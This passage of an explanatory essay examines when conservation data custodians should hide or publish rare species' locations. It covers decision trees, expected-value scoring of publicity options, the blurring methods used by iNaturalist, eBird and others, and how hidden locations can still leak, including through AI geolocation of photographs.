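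Before Tulloch and colleagues published their decision tree, British officials had already relied on wardens to make it safe to release the locations of the large blue butterfly. The decision tree adds a step for checking in every case whether protection would make release safe, and an incentive to arrange protection where there is none.

Tulloch and colleagues also give more weight to what publication can achieve. By their account, publicising the locations of coelacanths, rare deep-water fish that divers had found off South Africa in 2000, helped to create marine protected areas and a research programme that attracted over $6 million from governments. The risk was small because the fish live in deep caves that collectors can hardly reach. Tulloch also told the University of Queensland (2018) that Australia's grassland earless dragon, a small lizard, had gained protection because published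 data showed that it was in trouble. Neither example shows that exact coordinates had to be public. News of a living coelacanth might have attracted the money by itself, and a government can protect a lizard using data that it receives in confidence.

### Has GBIF answered the complaint about benefits?

Tulloch and colleagues complained that GBIF's 2008 guide did not consider the benefits of publishing data. Chapman's 2020 edition does not cite their paper and only partly addresses their complaint. Chapman asks about the harm that secrecy can cause and recognises that some species are in more danger from people who destroy them unknowingly than from collectors. His principles also start from the view that open information generally helps the environment.

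That covers the harm that openness prevents. The guide has no question about other benefits openness might bring, such as research money, a new reserve or volunteers who find another population. The mismatched answers also leave custodians without a standard statement for recording that secrecy would hurt a species. British officials had clearer instructions in 2007, when the Open Information Network told them to weigh the risks of withholding against its benefits. Chapman asks whether a species is safer in some places, such as conservation zones, but not whether new protection could make release safe.

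### Who answers the questions?

A decision tree works only if people can agree on the answer at each branch, and in *Decision trees for data publishing may exacerbate conservation conflict* (2019), Minderman, Cusack and colleagues argue that they often cannot. Their example is the hen harrier, a bird of prey that people kill illegally on British moors managed for grouse shooting. One person may answer that conservation measures are in place because the law protects harriers, while another may answer that they are not because the law is hard to enforce. The two then reach opposite decisions about the same nests. Publishing the data might help people kill harriers, but hiding it may look authoritarian to some of those involved and make the conflict worse.

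Tulloch and colleagues partly anticipated this by telling users to watch for laws that nobody implements, but they did not say whose judgement should prevail. Minderman and colleagues want a more flexible process that involves everyone with a stake, and they doubt that anyone needs a decision tree when there is no disagreement. This goes a little too far. A custodian working alone still benefits from a checklist, and written answers at least show opponents where they disagree. But someone still has to settle the disagreement, because the tree does not.

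iNaturalist has a procedure for this. In *What is geoprivacy?*, it explains that users can flag a species whose setting they think is wrong. Volunteer curators and conservation organisations then discuss it and try to reach a consensus that includes outside experts, such as staff of government wildlife departments. If they fail, iNaturalist's staff and its national partners decide. That may not satisfy a gamekeeper or a harrier campaigner, but everybody can see who makes the decision.

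Other critics found a problem with what the tree recommends. In *Consider species specialism when publishing datasets*, Lunghi, Corti and colleagues (2019) applied it to European cave salamanders, which are threatened mainly by cave tourism and habitat damage. Under the tree's recommendations, they would publish either the locations without the species' names or a detailed map of suitable habitat. Neither would hide these salamanders, because each species has such a small range that anyone who knows the ranges can tell which one lives in a given cave. The salamanders also need such specific conditions that a good habitat map can lead people to them.

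This is the same weakness as in the case of the moth and the aspens. A custodian using Chapman's guide might notice it, because Chapman asks whether someone could combine the data with other sources. He asks more about how a person might uncover what was hidden, while Tulloch and colleagues ask more about benefits and protection, so a careful custodian would probably want to use both.

### What journals allow

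Journals have been less systematic than databases. Lindenmayer and Scheele reported in 2017 that *Zootaxa*, which publishes many descriptions of new species, had begun to accept descriptions without locations, and that *PLOS ONE*, which normally expects authors to make their data public, had exemptions for endangered species. But they also found that policies varied between journals and that nobody enforced them consistently. Permission to omit a location only helps if authors use it, and all ten of the descriptions that Altherr and Lameter examined in 2020 included precise coordinates.

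Some scientists and editors have privately arranged to hide locations. Serpent Research's *Call to keep secrets on rare species draws reluctant support* (2017) reports that Mark Burgman, then editor-in-chief of *Conservation Biology*, once published a paper on a newly discovered plant with a map that he and the journal had altered so that nobody could work out the location. In the 1980s, Burgman had managed an Australian state government database that gave only approximate locations for certain species. An altered map can protect a plant, but it may also mislead other scientists, and under Chapman's rules the authors would have to tell readers what they had changed.

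Paywalls are no substitute for these decisions. Georgina Cronin, a research librarian at the University of Cambridge, argues in *Conservation science in a world of poaching*, a guest post for the journal publisher PeerJ, that people can now get research in too many ways for paywalls to keep out the wrong readers. She wants researchers to make their data safe before they release it. That leaves much of the decision to authors, who know the species well but may not know what collectors will pay for it.

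### The mistake of hiding every threatened species

The easiest rule for a database is to hide every species on a list of threatened ones. Software can apply it automatically, without any judgement about collectors or builders. It is also tempting, since 86% of respondents to GBIF's survey classed rare or threatened species with legal protection as sensitive. Chapman's 2007 report therefore recommended using a list of sensitive species only to prompt custodians to make a decision, not to impose blanket restrictions.

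Britain's national database follows the same principle. NBN Atlas (2019) states that rarity alone does not make a species sensitive, and its advice to data suppliers uses the example of a pond with great crested newts. A developer might well damage the pond, but publishing the record is more likely to prevent accidental damage than to cause harm. Government conservation bodies and other experts agree on the list of species whose locations the atlas blurs, so suppliers do not have to assess their own records. A species can be on the list for Wales but not for Scotland.

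iNaturalist's written rule is similar. The site is supposed to hide a species automatically only if disclosing its location would make the threats to it worse. In Australia, however, it had come to hide about 2,800 species, many of them solely because of their status on the IUCN's global list. An iNaturalist user called thebeachcomber, who works with the site's data at the Atlas of Living Australia, explained the problem in a post announcing a review. Some plants in Western Australia were hidden because the IUCN classed them as vulnerable or near threatened, although they were fairly common and neither the state nor the federal government listed them. For other species, the danger came from fires, rising seas or new housing, none of which secrecy would prevent.

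The post describes how the rule could backfire. Someone photographs a plant on a block of bush that a developer is about to clear, and iNaturalist automatically hides the location. By the time anybody obtains the true coordinates, the plant has gone. This is a hypothetical case, so it shows how secrecy could do harm but not how often it does. (A blanket rule could fail in the same way in AI. If a developer withheld every dataset about viruses, it would hide many that are useful for medicine and of little help to an attacker. That is an inference, since none of these custodians discusses AI.)

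The figure of 2,800 was too high, possibly by several hundred, because iNaturalist keeps a record hidden if anyone has ever identified it as a sensitive species, even by mistake. Without this rule, three people could expose a hidden orchid's location by deliberately misidentifying it as a common plant. But the rule also hid 41 Australian records of the sulphur-crested cockatoo, which is not on iNaturalist's sensitive list, because someone had once misidentified each bird as a threatened cockatoo from Southeast Asia.

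The reviewer set out to make public the locations of every species that the site was hiding in Australia only because of its IUCN status, including the swamp tiger butterfly. Species on state or federal sensitive lists stayed hidden, and so did any record whose observer had chosen to hide it. The reviewer then published a list of the species assessed and invited objections. One user noticed that locations for the greater glider, a marsupial that tour guides look for with spotlights, were visible in Queensland. The state considers the species sensitive, so the reviewer hid them again and explained that someone else had made them public by mistake before the review.

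Another commenter, who surveys sites for proposed wind farms, questioned how much difference the change would make to builders. Surveyors usually start with every species recorded within 50 kilometres, so they have a reasonable chance of finding a hidden species anyway. That is a fair point about large projects with professional surveyors, but it applies less when someone is clearing a single block. The commenter also said that developers and governments usually don't care even when a surveyor finds a rare species. If that is right, opening the records will save fewer plants than the reviewer hoped.

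## When does partial secrecy beat openness?

Custodians often announce that a species exists but keep its location secret. Tulloch and colleagues recommend this for some species, but their decision tree doesn't account for the value of publicity or the chance that the location gets out anyway. Other ecologists have tried to model both.

### The rhinos of Kalimantan

In 2013, conservationists announced that Sumatran rhinoceroses survived in Kalimantan, the Indonesian part of Borneo, where biologists had assumed they were extinct by 1986. The conservationists did not reveal the exact location, but they hoped public pressure would make governments enforce the species' legal protection.

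Meijaard and Nijman, in *Secrecy considerations for conserving Lazarus species* (2014), questioned the announcement. (A Lazarus species is one that turns up after people thought it was extinct.) Hunters had told them that tracking a few scattered rhinos through about 200,000 square kilometres of forest no longer paid, and the two researchers suspected the rhinos had survived because nobody was looking for them. The published videos showed the habitat and even a wallow, the best place to kill a rhino, and the researchers thought a hunter might be able to work out roughly where the animals were. Unconfirmed rumours soon spread that professional hunters had arrived from Sumatra.

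Meijaard and Nijman drew graphs of how the harms and benefits might change over time. If the danger is already growing, for example because the last habitat is due to be destroyed, publicity may be the best way to stop it. If the danger is steady, or if publicity would increase the danger faster than the benefits, they recommend secrecy, which gives conservationists time to count the animals and find capable partners. This rule of thumb is useful for deciding whether to publicise, but not for deciding how much to reveal.

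Gerard Ryan and Christopher Baker responded in 2016 with a formula that included the chance of a leak. The main equation was wrong as printed, and they corrected it in a 2019 *Corrigendum*. The formula also compared publicity only with silence, and assumed that silence had no benefits. Ryan, Nicholson and colleagues replaced it with a score that a custodian can calculate separately for each option, in *The costs and benefits of publicising species discoveries*.

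### Calculating the score

For any option *d*, the custodian estimates its benefit, B_d, and its cost, C_d. The custodian also estimates p_d, the chance that the information becomes public anyway, through a leak or an accidental discovery, and C_p, the cost if everything is public. The score is:

score = B_d − C_d − p_d(C_p − C_d)

The score is an expected value, the average of the possible outcomes weighted by how likely each one is. With probability 1 − p_d, the information stays secret and the result is B_d − C_d. With probability p_d, it leaks and the cost changes to C_p, so the result is B_d − C_p. Weighting each result by its probability and adding them gives the score, B_d − (1 − p_d)C_d − p_dC_p. For full publicity, the score is the benefit minus the cost. The arithmetic isn't specific to wildlife, so an AI developer could use it too.

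Here is an invented example in arbitrary units:

| Option | Benefit | Cost | Chance of a leak | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Public | 100 | 80 | Already public | 100 − 80 = 20 |
| Partial | 70 | 20 | 0.3 | 70 − 20 − 0.3 × 60 = 32 |
| Secret | 20 | 5 | 0.1 | 20 − 5 − 0.1 × 75 = 7.5 |

In this example, partial secrecy beats openness because it gives up 30 units of benefit but has a 70% chance of avoiding 60 units of harm, which is worth 42 on average. In general, partial secrecy is better if the harm it could avoid, multiplied by the chance that the information doesn't leak, is greater than the benefit it gives up. Here, the two options tie when the chance of a leak is 50%, and openness is better above that. At 60%, partial secrecy scores only 14. Full secrecy would lose to openness even if it never leaked, because it would score only 15.

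The formula assumes that a leak leaves the benefit unchanged, but a leak could raise or lower it. If a leak attracted all the donations and public support that an open announcement would have, the benefit would rise to 100, and partial secrecy would never do worse than openness in this example. If landowners and donors instead felt betrayed and withdrew all their support, the benefit would fall to zero, and openness would do better once the chance of a leak passed about 0.23.

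When the outcome is uncertain, the option with the highest score is not always the safest for the species. Ryan and colleagues reason that it is, because they treat the score as the change in resources available for conserving the species, and more resources mean a lower probability of extinction. In the example, partial secrecy has a 70% chance of scoring 50 and a 30% chance of scoring −10, while openness is certain to score 20. If the species will survive with any positive score and die out with a negative one, openness is safer despite its lower average score. A custodian responsible for one small population should therefore consider the worst outcome as well as the average.

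### How likely is a leak?

Meijaard and Nijman expect news of an exciting discovery to leak eventually, as staff tell their families and donors tell their business partners. But large groups can sometimes keep a secret for a while. At the height of the surveys for the ivory-billed woodpecker, a possibly extinct American bird, more than 200 people knew about the search, and the team had agreed not to tell the public until the research was finished. Meijaard and Nijman also point out that gossip reaches far fewer people than a global announcement. The score doesn't reflect this difference, because it counts every leak as if it did as much harm as full publicity.

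The chance that a secret has leaked also grows over time. If the risk is 5% each year, that chance passes 50% in the fourteenth year, which is when openness becomes the better choice in the invented example. But the score doesn't account for timing, and a leak does less harm if conservationists have spent those 14 years protecting the site. Ryan and colleagues suggest reassessing the options as protection improves, as happened with the night parrot.

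The Wollemi pine, an Australian rainforest tree, shows that people who find a secret site can do serious harm without stealing anything. According to the Department of Climate Change, Energy, the Environment and Water's *National Recovery Plan for the Wollemi Pine (Wollemia nobilis)* (2025), the government has never released the exact location of the only wild population, which has 45 adult trees and 46 juveniles. But in 2005, scientists detected a root-attacking mould in one of its four stands, which unauthorised visitors probably brought in on dirty shoes or equipment.

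In the same year, a scheme began selling cultivated pines to the public, mainly to reduce illegal collecting from the wild. It has raised money for conservation, and the department now considers the risk of illegal collecting much lower. Here, the benefits of publicity seem to have lasted despite the breach, as assumed in the formula.

### Four imaginary species

To test the formula, Ryan and colleagues invented four species and varied both what the public knew and who received the exact location. For one species that was valuable on illegal markets, they put the chance of a leak at 1% if only the government had the exact location and the public knew nothing. Telling local community groups as well raised this to 10%. If the public knew the species' name and the protected area where it lived, the chance was 40% if only the government had the exact location and 80% if local groups had it too.

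Secrecy was best for this species. Keeping the location within government scored 940,100, while full publicity scored −2 million. Secrecy also suited a species that tourists might disturb and an invasive species that people might spread. Openness was best only for a species whose value was mainly intrinsic.

Ryan and colleagues' own inputs don't support their further conclusion that involving fewer groups was better for species at risk from poachers or tourists. For the poached species, their preprint gives a score of 691,000 for telling both the government and local groups, but the formula gives 991,000, which is higher than the score for telling the government alone. The extra benefit of including local groups only just outweighs the greater risk of a leak. If the chance of a leak were 12% instead of 10%, telling only the government would be better, and few custodians could estimate that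 chance so precisely. For the tourism species, including local groups scores higher even in the preprint's own table.

In the simulation, partial publicity could not beat full secrecy for any of these species. The benefit depended only on which groups received the exact location, so telling the public the species' name could add costs and risks but no benefit. The simulation left out the main reason for partial publicity, which is that a name alone can attract money and support.

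### Asking the people who kept the secrets

Ryan and colleagues then looked for real discoveries and rediscoveries where somebody had withheld at least some information. For each species, they sent a questionnaire to one person who knew about the decision. Eight people replied, but one could not provide numbers, which left seven sets of estimates.

The questionnaire covered three options: publishing the species' identity and a location precise enough to find it, publishing the identity with a vague location or none, and keeping both secret. Informants gave the lowest, highest and most likely values for each option's benefits and costs, and said how confident they were that the true value lay within that range. They had to express these values in money, in a currency of their choice. They gave only a single best estimate for the chance of a leak, so the analysis doesn't account for uncertainty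 about it.

Ryan and colleagues fitted a probability curve to each estimate of benefit or cost. They then ran a Monte Carlo simulation, drawing values at random from the curves and calculating the scores 1,000 times for each species. The table shows which option was most often best and which was most often worst. The last column shows the result of a simpler check, which puts the informants' most likely values straight into the formula.

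| Species | Most often best | Most often worst | Best on most likely values |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alpine tree frog | Partial (55%) | Secret (54%) | Public, if a leak is possible |
| Giant ibis | Public (60%) | Secret (59%) | Public |
| Red handfish | Partial (50%) | Secret (44%) | Partial |
| Smooth newt | Public (61%) | Partial (46%) | Secret |
| Unnamed species | Partial (46%) | Partial (48%) | Secret, by a tiny margin |
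| Tiger | Partial (50%) | Secret (75%) | Public and partial tie |
| Wollemi pine | Partial (82%) | Secret (78%) | Partial |

In the simulation, partial publicity was most often best for five of the seven species, and full secrecy was most often worst for five. If each estimate is set to its most likely value, partial publicity wins outright for only two. (The preprint's tables leave out the leak estimates, so full secrecy could still win for the handfish if partial publicity leaked much more easily.) The simulation can reasonably give a different answer when a benefit or cost might turn out to be very large, because that possibility raises the average but not the most likely value. But its answer then depends on the shape of the curve fitted to the estimates, a shape that Ryan and colleagues had to choose because they did not ask informants about it. They call the fitting "illustrative rather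 than definitive".

The case for partial publicity is strongest for the Wollemi pine. The informant for the pine expected partial publicity to bring more benefit than full publicity (40 against 25) at a much lower cost (8 against 35). On those values, partial publicity would be the better choice even if a leak were certain. The handfish informant expected the same benefit from both options, but put the cost at 20,000 for partial publicity and 500,000 for full publicity. Both informants thought publishing the name would bring in all the support, and publishing the exact location would mostly add danger.

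### The odd case of the newt

The smooth newt was the only species for which one option, full publicity, had "first-order stochastic dominance" over both others, meaning that it was at least as likely as either alternative to reach any given score. An option can dominate without being best every time, and publicity was best for the newt in only 61% of the runs. *Stochastic Dominance to Account for Uncertainty and Risk in Conservation Decisions* (Canessa, Ewen and colleagues, 2016) had earlier illustrated the method, which is more common in economics, with an endangered Australian frog.

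However, the values that the informant considered most likely strongly favour secrecy. They were a benefit of 800,000 and a cost of 100,000 for secrecy, compared with a benefit of 50,000 and a cost of 800,000 for publicity. The reversal comes from how Ryan and colleagues handled the informant's low confidence. The informant put the benefit of publicity between zero and 1 million, but was only 20% confident in that range. The fitted curve could not go below zero, so it put the other 80% of the probability above 1 million. Its midpoint was about 6.4 million, more than 120 times the informant's most likely value. If the informant meant "I have little idea", the apparent dominance of publicity comes from the method.

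The newts were probably pests as well. Ryan and colleagues do not say which newts they meant, but one of the co-authors, Michael McCarthy, had also worked with Tingley, Weeks and colleagues on a study of smooth newts. *European newts establish in Australia* reported that the newts were breeding in Melbourne, probably after pet owners released them or let them escape. If Ryan and colleagues meant these newts, a method for minimising a species' chance of extinction has the wrong goal. Publicity might still help managers find the newts, since a member of the public discovered the first one in 2011. But it could also help people spread them, which is why secrecy was best for the imaginary invasive species.

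The unnamed species is even less informative. Its informant gave the same range of costs for all three options, with a most likely value of 2.5 billion, while the highest estimate of any benefit was 15 million. The simulation drew the costs separately for each option, so which one won depended heavily on chance. This probably explains why partial publicity was both the most frequent winner and the most frequent loser.

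### Who benefits, and who bears the risk?

The sample is just eight species, and Ryan and colleagues chose only cases where someone had already withheld information, so it includes nobody who had published everything. Information about six of the species was already partly public, so many informants were assessing the policy in force, and some may have been defending their own decision. None of the informants said they had used a structured method at the time, and several found it hard to estimate how large the costs and benefits were.

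Measuring the options in money makes them easy to compare, but some reasons for secrecy are hard to price. These included respecting the wishes of local Indigenous peoples and preventing "taxonomic vandalism", where people rush to name new species without proper evidence.

Publicity can also raise money that doesn't help the species. Every informant named funding as a benefit of publicity, but they most often expected benefits to go to government agencies and conservation groups, not necessarily to the species. The drawback they named most often was poaching, and they most often expected the burden to fall on government agencies and the species. An agency that receives a donation may spend it on guards for the new population or on something else. The score counts the money as a benefit to the species either way, so it may make publicity look better than it is.

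Discoverers have their own reasons to go public. Meijaard and Nijman mention pressure from sponsors, the satisfaction of announcing a rediscovery, and the fear that someone else will claim it first. They knew of two other unpublicized rediscoveries and said they were keeping quiet for the time being. Some informants in the later study said benefits to reputation had played no part in their decisions, a claim that is hard to verify.

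Even with perfect estimates, two sensible managers could choose differently because one is more willing to take risks. The likely scores of the three options overlapped widely for most species. For the tiger, partial publicity was most often the best option, but full publicity was least often the worst (12.4% of the time, compared with 12.9% for partial publicity). A manager who mainly wanted to avoid the worst option might therefore publish the tiger's location, although the difference is too small to justify doing so.

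## How are locations blurred?

Partial secrecy works only if the public version hides the site. A custodian can round the coordinates, replace them with a region, move the point at random, or publish the place without naming the species. Some of these methods hide less than they appear to, and some mislead honest users more than necessary.

### Rounding the coordinates

Most records give a location as latitude and longitude in decimal degrees, so the simplest way to blur the location is to drop some of the decimals. Chapman links each of his four sensitivity categories to a level of rounding. The distances and areas below are calculated for the equator.

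| Sensitivity | What the public sees | Side of the cell | Area of the cell |
|---|---|---|---|
| Extreme | Nothing, a large region, or coordinates to 1 degree | 111 km | 12,300 sq km |
| High | Coordinates to 0.1 degree | 11 km | 123 sq km |
| Medium | Coordinates to 0.01 degree | 1.1 km | 1.2 sq km |
| Low | Coordinates to 0.001 degree | 111 m | 1.2 hectares |

Each step multiplies the area by 100, so a custodian who thinks one square kilometre is too small has to jump to more than a hundred. The cells also get smaller towards the poles, because lines of longitude converge there. At 60 degrees north, roughly the latitude of Oslo, a 0.1-degree cell is half as wide as at the equator and covers about 62 square kilometres. A grid measured in kilometres would give the same protection everywhere. Chapman still prefers degrees because they are easier to use, and because databases exchange records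 in degrees and converting from a metric grid loses precision.

Other custodians have chosen different sizes. South Africa's national biodiversity institute blurs locations to a single level, a quarter of a degree (about 25 km), which Chapman considers inflexible and easy to misread. *Quality-checked species records from the German citizen science platform ArtenFinder* (2025) reports that the platform publishes only the centre of a five-kilometre square for every threatened or rare species. Chapman advises against this kind of blanket rule.

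### Grid squares or regions?

A custodian can also replace the coordinates with a county, a river basin or another region. Many respondents to GBIF's survey thought this was more secure than a grid, but it makes the data less useful. Counties vary in size, so the same rule can hide one plant in a vast area and another in a small one. Boundaries also change, which makes old and new records hard to compare.

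Reporting a location as a region causes trouble when a database requires a point. Chapman warns that if the custodian supplies the middle of the region, a coastal species may appear hundreds of kilometres inland. He thinks it is often better to give no coordinates, or to give them with a very large stated uncertainty.

*Camera-trapping* (2024), a dataset from three mountain pastures in the Pyrenees, avoids some of this confusion. It gives the location of each camera as the centre of either a 400-metre square or the whole pasture, and includes separate files with the outlines of the squares. A user can therefore map the area where the camera might be, instead of treating the centre as the real site.

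### How iNaturalist stopped giving away the centre

iNaturalist began hiding locations in May 2011. Ken-ichi (2011), in *conservation status, obscured coordinates, ranges*, announced on the site's mailing list that public maps would show threatened species at a random point within 5 km of the true one. Ken-ichi, one of the site's developers, had chosen the distance "somewhat arbitrarily" and asked users for advice. Several of them worried about collectors, and eight days later iNaturalist doubled the distance to 10 km.

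The main weakness was that the true site was at the centre of the circle, and a larger circle did not fix this. Each record got its own random point, so someone with many records from one site could average the points, and most of the error would cancel out. Charlie Hohn, a naturalist in Vermont, wrote in 2015 that he had recorded hundreds of observations at home and that, if he relied on the random points, they would form "a huge bulls eye" around his house.

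The rate at which the errors cancel is easy to work out. Suppose that the points fall evenly over a circle of radius R around the site. The average squared distance between a point and the site is then R²/2. Averaging n independent points divides this by n, so the typical error (the root mean square) is:

error = √(R²/2n) = R/√(2n)

With a radius of 10 km, the typical error is 7.1 km for one record, 2.2 km for ten and 0.7 km for a hundred.

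Medical researchers tested the same weakness on patients' addresses. Cassa, Wieland and Mandl (2008), in *Re-identification of home addresses from spatial locations anonymized by Gaussian skew*, invented 10,000 addresses in Boston and blurred each one 50 times. A single blurred copy was 0.69 km from the true address on average. The average of ten copies was about 0.2 km away, and the average of fifty about 0.1 km, as the square-root rule predicts. Averaging works only if you know which points belong to the same address. For wildlife, that would be fairly easy with a nest or an old tree that people visit every year, and harder with an animal that wanders.

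iNaturalist now uses fixed cells. It divides the map into rectangles of 0.2 by 0.2 degrees and shows a hidden record at a random point in whichever rectangle contains the true site. This can be hard to tell from the outside. In *Published article on approaches to reporting sensitive species*, a discussion on the site's forum, one user believed that iNaturalist drew a new box around each true location. Another disproved this with two hidden observations from within 100 metres of each other, which had exactly the same box.

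Fixing the cell removes the weakness, because the random point depends only on which cell the site is in. Averaging a thousand points gives roughly the centre of the cell, wherever in the cell the plant is growing, so a thousand records reveal no more about its location than one.

At the equator, a cell measures about 22.1 by 22.3 km, or roughly 490 square kilometres. The area shrinks with the cosine of the latitude, so at 60 degrees north it is about 250 square kilometres. The forum users also discussed a species found only on one island in Ontario. The island is about 11 km long, but it seems to straddle two cells, so the public points were scattered over 45 km, much of it water.

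Points in the water used to be a security problem too. In 2015 a park in Ontario complained that when iNaturalist put a land species almost 10 km offshore, there was very little land within 10 km of the point. Scott Loarie, the site's co-director, replied that a searcher would have to cover 157 square kilometres on average. This is correct for a straight shoreline, where half of the 10 km circle is land, but the park was worried about the cases where the random point fell far offshore. With a fixed cell, the area to search no longer depends on a random draw, though a cell that is nearly all sea still leaves little land to search.

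iNaturalist offers only this one size of cell. In *Lightly obscure all records on iNaturalist*, a member of staff acknowledged that the cells are too large for some purposes and too small for others, but said the site was not considering more levels. The alternative is to make a record private, which removes its location altogether. iNaturalist advises using this sparingly, because other users need some idea of the place to identify a species or spot a mistake.

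### Is a false point ever better than a square?

Chapman strongly recommends against random displacement because it deliberately falsifies the data. Some people in GBIF's survey were "aghast" at the idea of faking coordinates, and others mentioned the extra work and the greater chance of mistakes. Chapman also says that a custodian can easily give different users squares of different sizes.

His objection applies only partly to iNaturalist. Its method is in effect coarsening, because its random points contain no more information than the cell does, even though they look like displacement. Tony Iwane of iNaturalist defended the points in *Sensitive species data*, a 2018 discussion. He said that they show that an observation exists, and that the map clearly marks them as obscured.

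Privacy researchers have a better argument for random displacement. Grid squares have sharp edges, so anybody who sees the square can rule out every site on the other side of the line, even one ten metres away. Random displacement can avoid ruling out any site completely. Imanda and Wright (2019), in *Location Privacy in Conservation*, propose a version called geo-indistinguishability, which limits how much one published point can reveal. For any two possible sites, x and x′, a distance r apart, it guarantees that:

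Pr(published point | x) ≤ e^(εr) × Pr(published point | x′)

The custodian chooses ε, and a smaller value gives more privacy. If ε is 0.001 per metre and two sites are 500 metres apart, no published point can be more than about 1.65 times as likely to come from one as from the other. This limit holds whatever else a poacher knows. The custodian can also calculate how much accuracy is lost, because the average displacement is 2/ε, or 2 km here. Imanda and Wright displaced the location of a Florida dive site, where people see hawksbill turtles, 512 times, and the average displacement was 1.9 km.

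But the guarantee covers only a single point. If the custodian draws a new point for each of ten records of the same nest, the exponents add up and the factor rises from 1.65 to about 148. Imanda and Wright recognise that several published points close together might help an attacker, but leave this for later work. They also point out that a turtle's nest must be on the beach, while a displaced point may land in the sea or in a village. Redrawing until a point lands on the beach may create a new weakness.

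Their paper also contains a mistake, a risk that GBIF's respondents mentioned. The derivation requires a direction chosen at random from the full circle, but the printed procedure chooses it from only a quarter of the circle. A custodian who copied it would shift every point in a direction within that same quarter, and the guarantee would fail.

Fixed grid cells are simpler and safer for a public database where many people record the same tree. Random displacement makes more sense when a researcher publishes a few sites once, as long as they keep the same false point for each site. For custodians who need two levels of blurring for different users, Cassa and colleagues suggest making the vaguer version by adding noise to the already blurred version rather than to the exact location. Someone who obtains both versions then learns no more than they would from the less blurred one alone. A grid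 has the same advantage if the small cells fit inside the large ones.

### Hiding the bird or hiding the place

eBird splits a sensitive record so that the public sees either the bird in a vague place or an exact place without the bird. Its range maps show sensitive species in squares of 100 km or 20 km, and no points appear when a user zooms in. A 20 km square covers 400 square kilometres at any latitude, so it hides a bird slightly less well than an iNaturalist cell does at the equator but considerably better than one in Norway.

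eBird removes sensitive species from an observer's public checklist but still shows the site. It also recalculates the species total, since a list of 41 species with a total of 42 would show that one was missing. It corrects the totals for popular birdwatching sites in the same way. Searches of a county or larger area include the species, but not the exact place, the date or the observer's name. Photographs also appear in these searches, but eBird removes the camera's metadata, which may include coordinates, and the link to the checklist.

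According to Audubon, eBird's global list had 325 entries at the start, and the team had to change code throughout the system to implement it. The settings can vary by region or season. For example, the Java sparrow is treated as sensitive in its native range but not in Puerto Rico, where people introduced it.

Observers can also hide a whole checklist, but this removes every species on it from eBird's research database, and eBird warns that the date and location may still appear in a public feed of recent checklists. In *Unclear on eBird rules re. Sensitive Species* (Smith, 2026), a birder in Maine asked whether to hide a checklist for a sensitive bird, because eBird's help pages seemed to recommend it while the site's prompts discouraged it. Another birder replied that eBird hides such species automatically.

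Custodians can also publish the place and hide the species' name, as Tulloch and colleagues recommend for *Rafflesia*. Chapman suggests giving only the genus or family, or stating how many sensitive species are present without naming them. This works only if readers cannot guess the species from the place, so it fails for cave salamanders.

### What the rest of the record reveals

Hiding the coordinates achieves little if a note in the same record names the wood. iNaturalist therefore replaces a detailed place name with a broader one, such as the state. South Africa's institute may also restrict habitat descriptions, because they can help someone infer the site, and population sizes, because they can affect how much collectors will pay.

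Dates can help reveal a hidden location because people usually record several species on one outing. If someone hides an orchid's location but publishes that of a common butterfly recorded a few minutes earlier, readers can tell roughly where the orchid is. In 2015, iNaturalist users asked the site to show only the month. Loarie preferred to keep the day because volunteers hold 24-hour surveys that depend on it. In a recent survey in Hawaii, nearly half the species were threatened.

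iNaturalist now shows only the month for some hidden records, but it acknowledges that the exact date is still available elsewhere in its system. A user in *Huge "Accuracy" Circles* adds that GBIF's copy has the blurred location but the true date. iNaturalist advises observers not to post unhidden records from near the same place and time.

A museum specimen's number can also reveal roughly where it was found. Collectors number their specimens in order, so specimen 412 probably came from near 411 and 413. Chapman proposes removing the collector's name and number from the sensitive record but leaving the neighbouring records alone, because curators use the sequence to find errors. He thinks an outsider would then be unlikely to connect the record to its neighbours, although someone who knew about the expedition might.

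Duplicate specimens are harder to control. A botanist often takes four to six specimens from the same plants and sends them to herbaria around the world. Years later, one herbarium may decide that the species is sensitive while another puts the full label online, including the location. The second herbarium may not know about the danger, or it may be in a country where the plant is a weed and people need to know where it grows. There is no universal numbering system for finding all the copies. GBIF and some national databases are trying to match duplicates by collector, number and date, which would help custodians but could also help anyone looking for an unblurred copy.

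The second source may be something other than a database, such as a newsletter. Hohn remembered someone who was very upset that iNaturalist might reveal a rare plant's location on a particular mountain. Hohn searched for the mountain's name and found a botanical society newsletter that described exactly where the plant grew. eBird now displays a notice next to sensitive species, asking users not to share the location on social media or mailing lists.

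Maps in journals can also reveal more than their authors intend. *Privacy Leakage from a Thousand Words* (2026) describes software that converts the dots on a map image back into coordinates, with errors of a tiny fraction of a pixel. An author who leaves out the table of coordinates but prints an accurate dot map may therefore hide very little. Coarsening the coordinates before drawing the map is safer.

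Even a search tool can reveal a hidden location. If iNaturalist compared true locations with any area a user drew, someone could draw smaller and smaller areas around a hidden plant until they found it. As a user explains in *SAR observations "escaping" project boundaries* (2019), the site therefore uses blurred locations for small areas and true ones only for searches of counties, states and countries. Another user complained that, as a result, a small nature reserve with many threatened species cannot show them off in its own project.

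People who know a species well can often narrow down its location within a cell without any leak. John Clare, who founded a website about newts and salamanders, wrote in the 2011 discussion that he had found rare species using only the county and a small extra detail, such as a habitat description or a photograph. For large mammals, the cell may be enough for poachers. An iNaturalist user argued that a cluster of rhino records, even blurred ones, indicates a healthy population that poachers could target. The user wanted much more blurring for endangered mammals, so that nobody could tell which reserve they were in.

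### Can AI find the place in a photograph?

Photographs are the hardest part of a record to blur, because the background may show where the photographer was standing. *Can poachers find animals from public camera trap images?* (Beery and Bondi, 2021) tested this risk at a research centre in Kenya that covers about 200 square kilometres. An existing AI model for locating photographs suggested areas covering Kenya, Tanzania and South Africa, which were too broad to help.

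Beery and Bondi then compared features in one camera's pictures with public satellite data. If they also knew the name of the research centre, they could narrow the search to about 2.1 square kilometres. With a published point displaced by up to 1 km, they could narrow it to 0.26 square kilometres. They call this an 87% reduction, which matches the drop from 2.1 to 0.26, but the reduction from the whole circle of 1 km radius would be about 92%. With a displacement of 10 km, 5.1 square kilometres remained, so the centre's name was more useful than the blurred coordinates.

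This demonstration used one camera out of a hundred, chosen because its surroundings looked distinctive. A camera facing dense undergrowth would probably be much harder to find.

AI models have improved a great deal since then, mostly at locating streets and holiday photographs. In 2023, a program discussed in Schneier's *AI Is Scarily Good at Guessing the Location of Random Photos* placed a campsite in Yellowstone to within about 35 miles, but misidentified a canyon in Idaho as a gorge in New Zealand. *Evaluating Precise Geolocation Inference Capabilities of Vision Language Models* (Jay, Nguyen and colleagues, 2025) tested general-purpose models on Google Street View images. Many had a median error below 300 km, which is impressive for a guess from a single picture but less useful to a poacher than a 20 km square.

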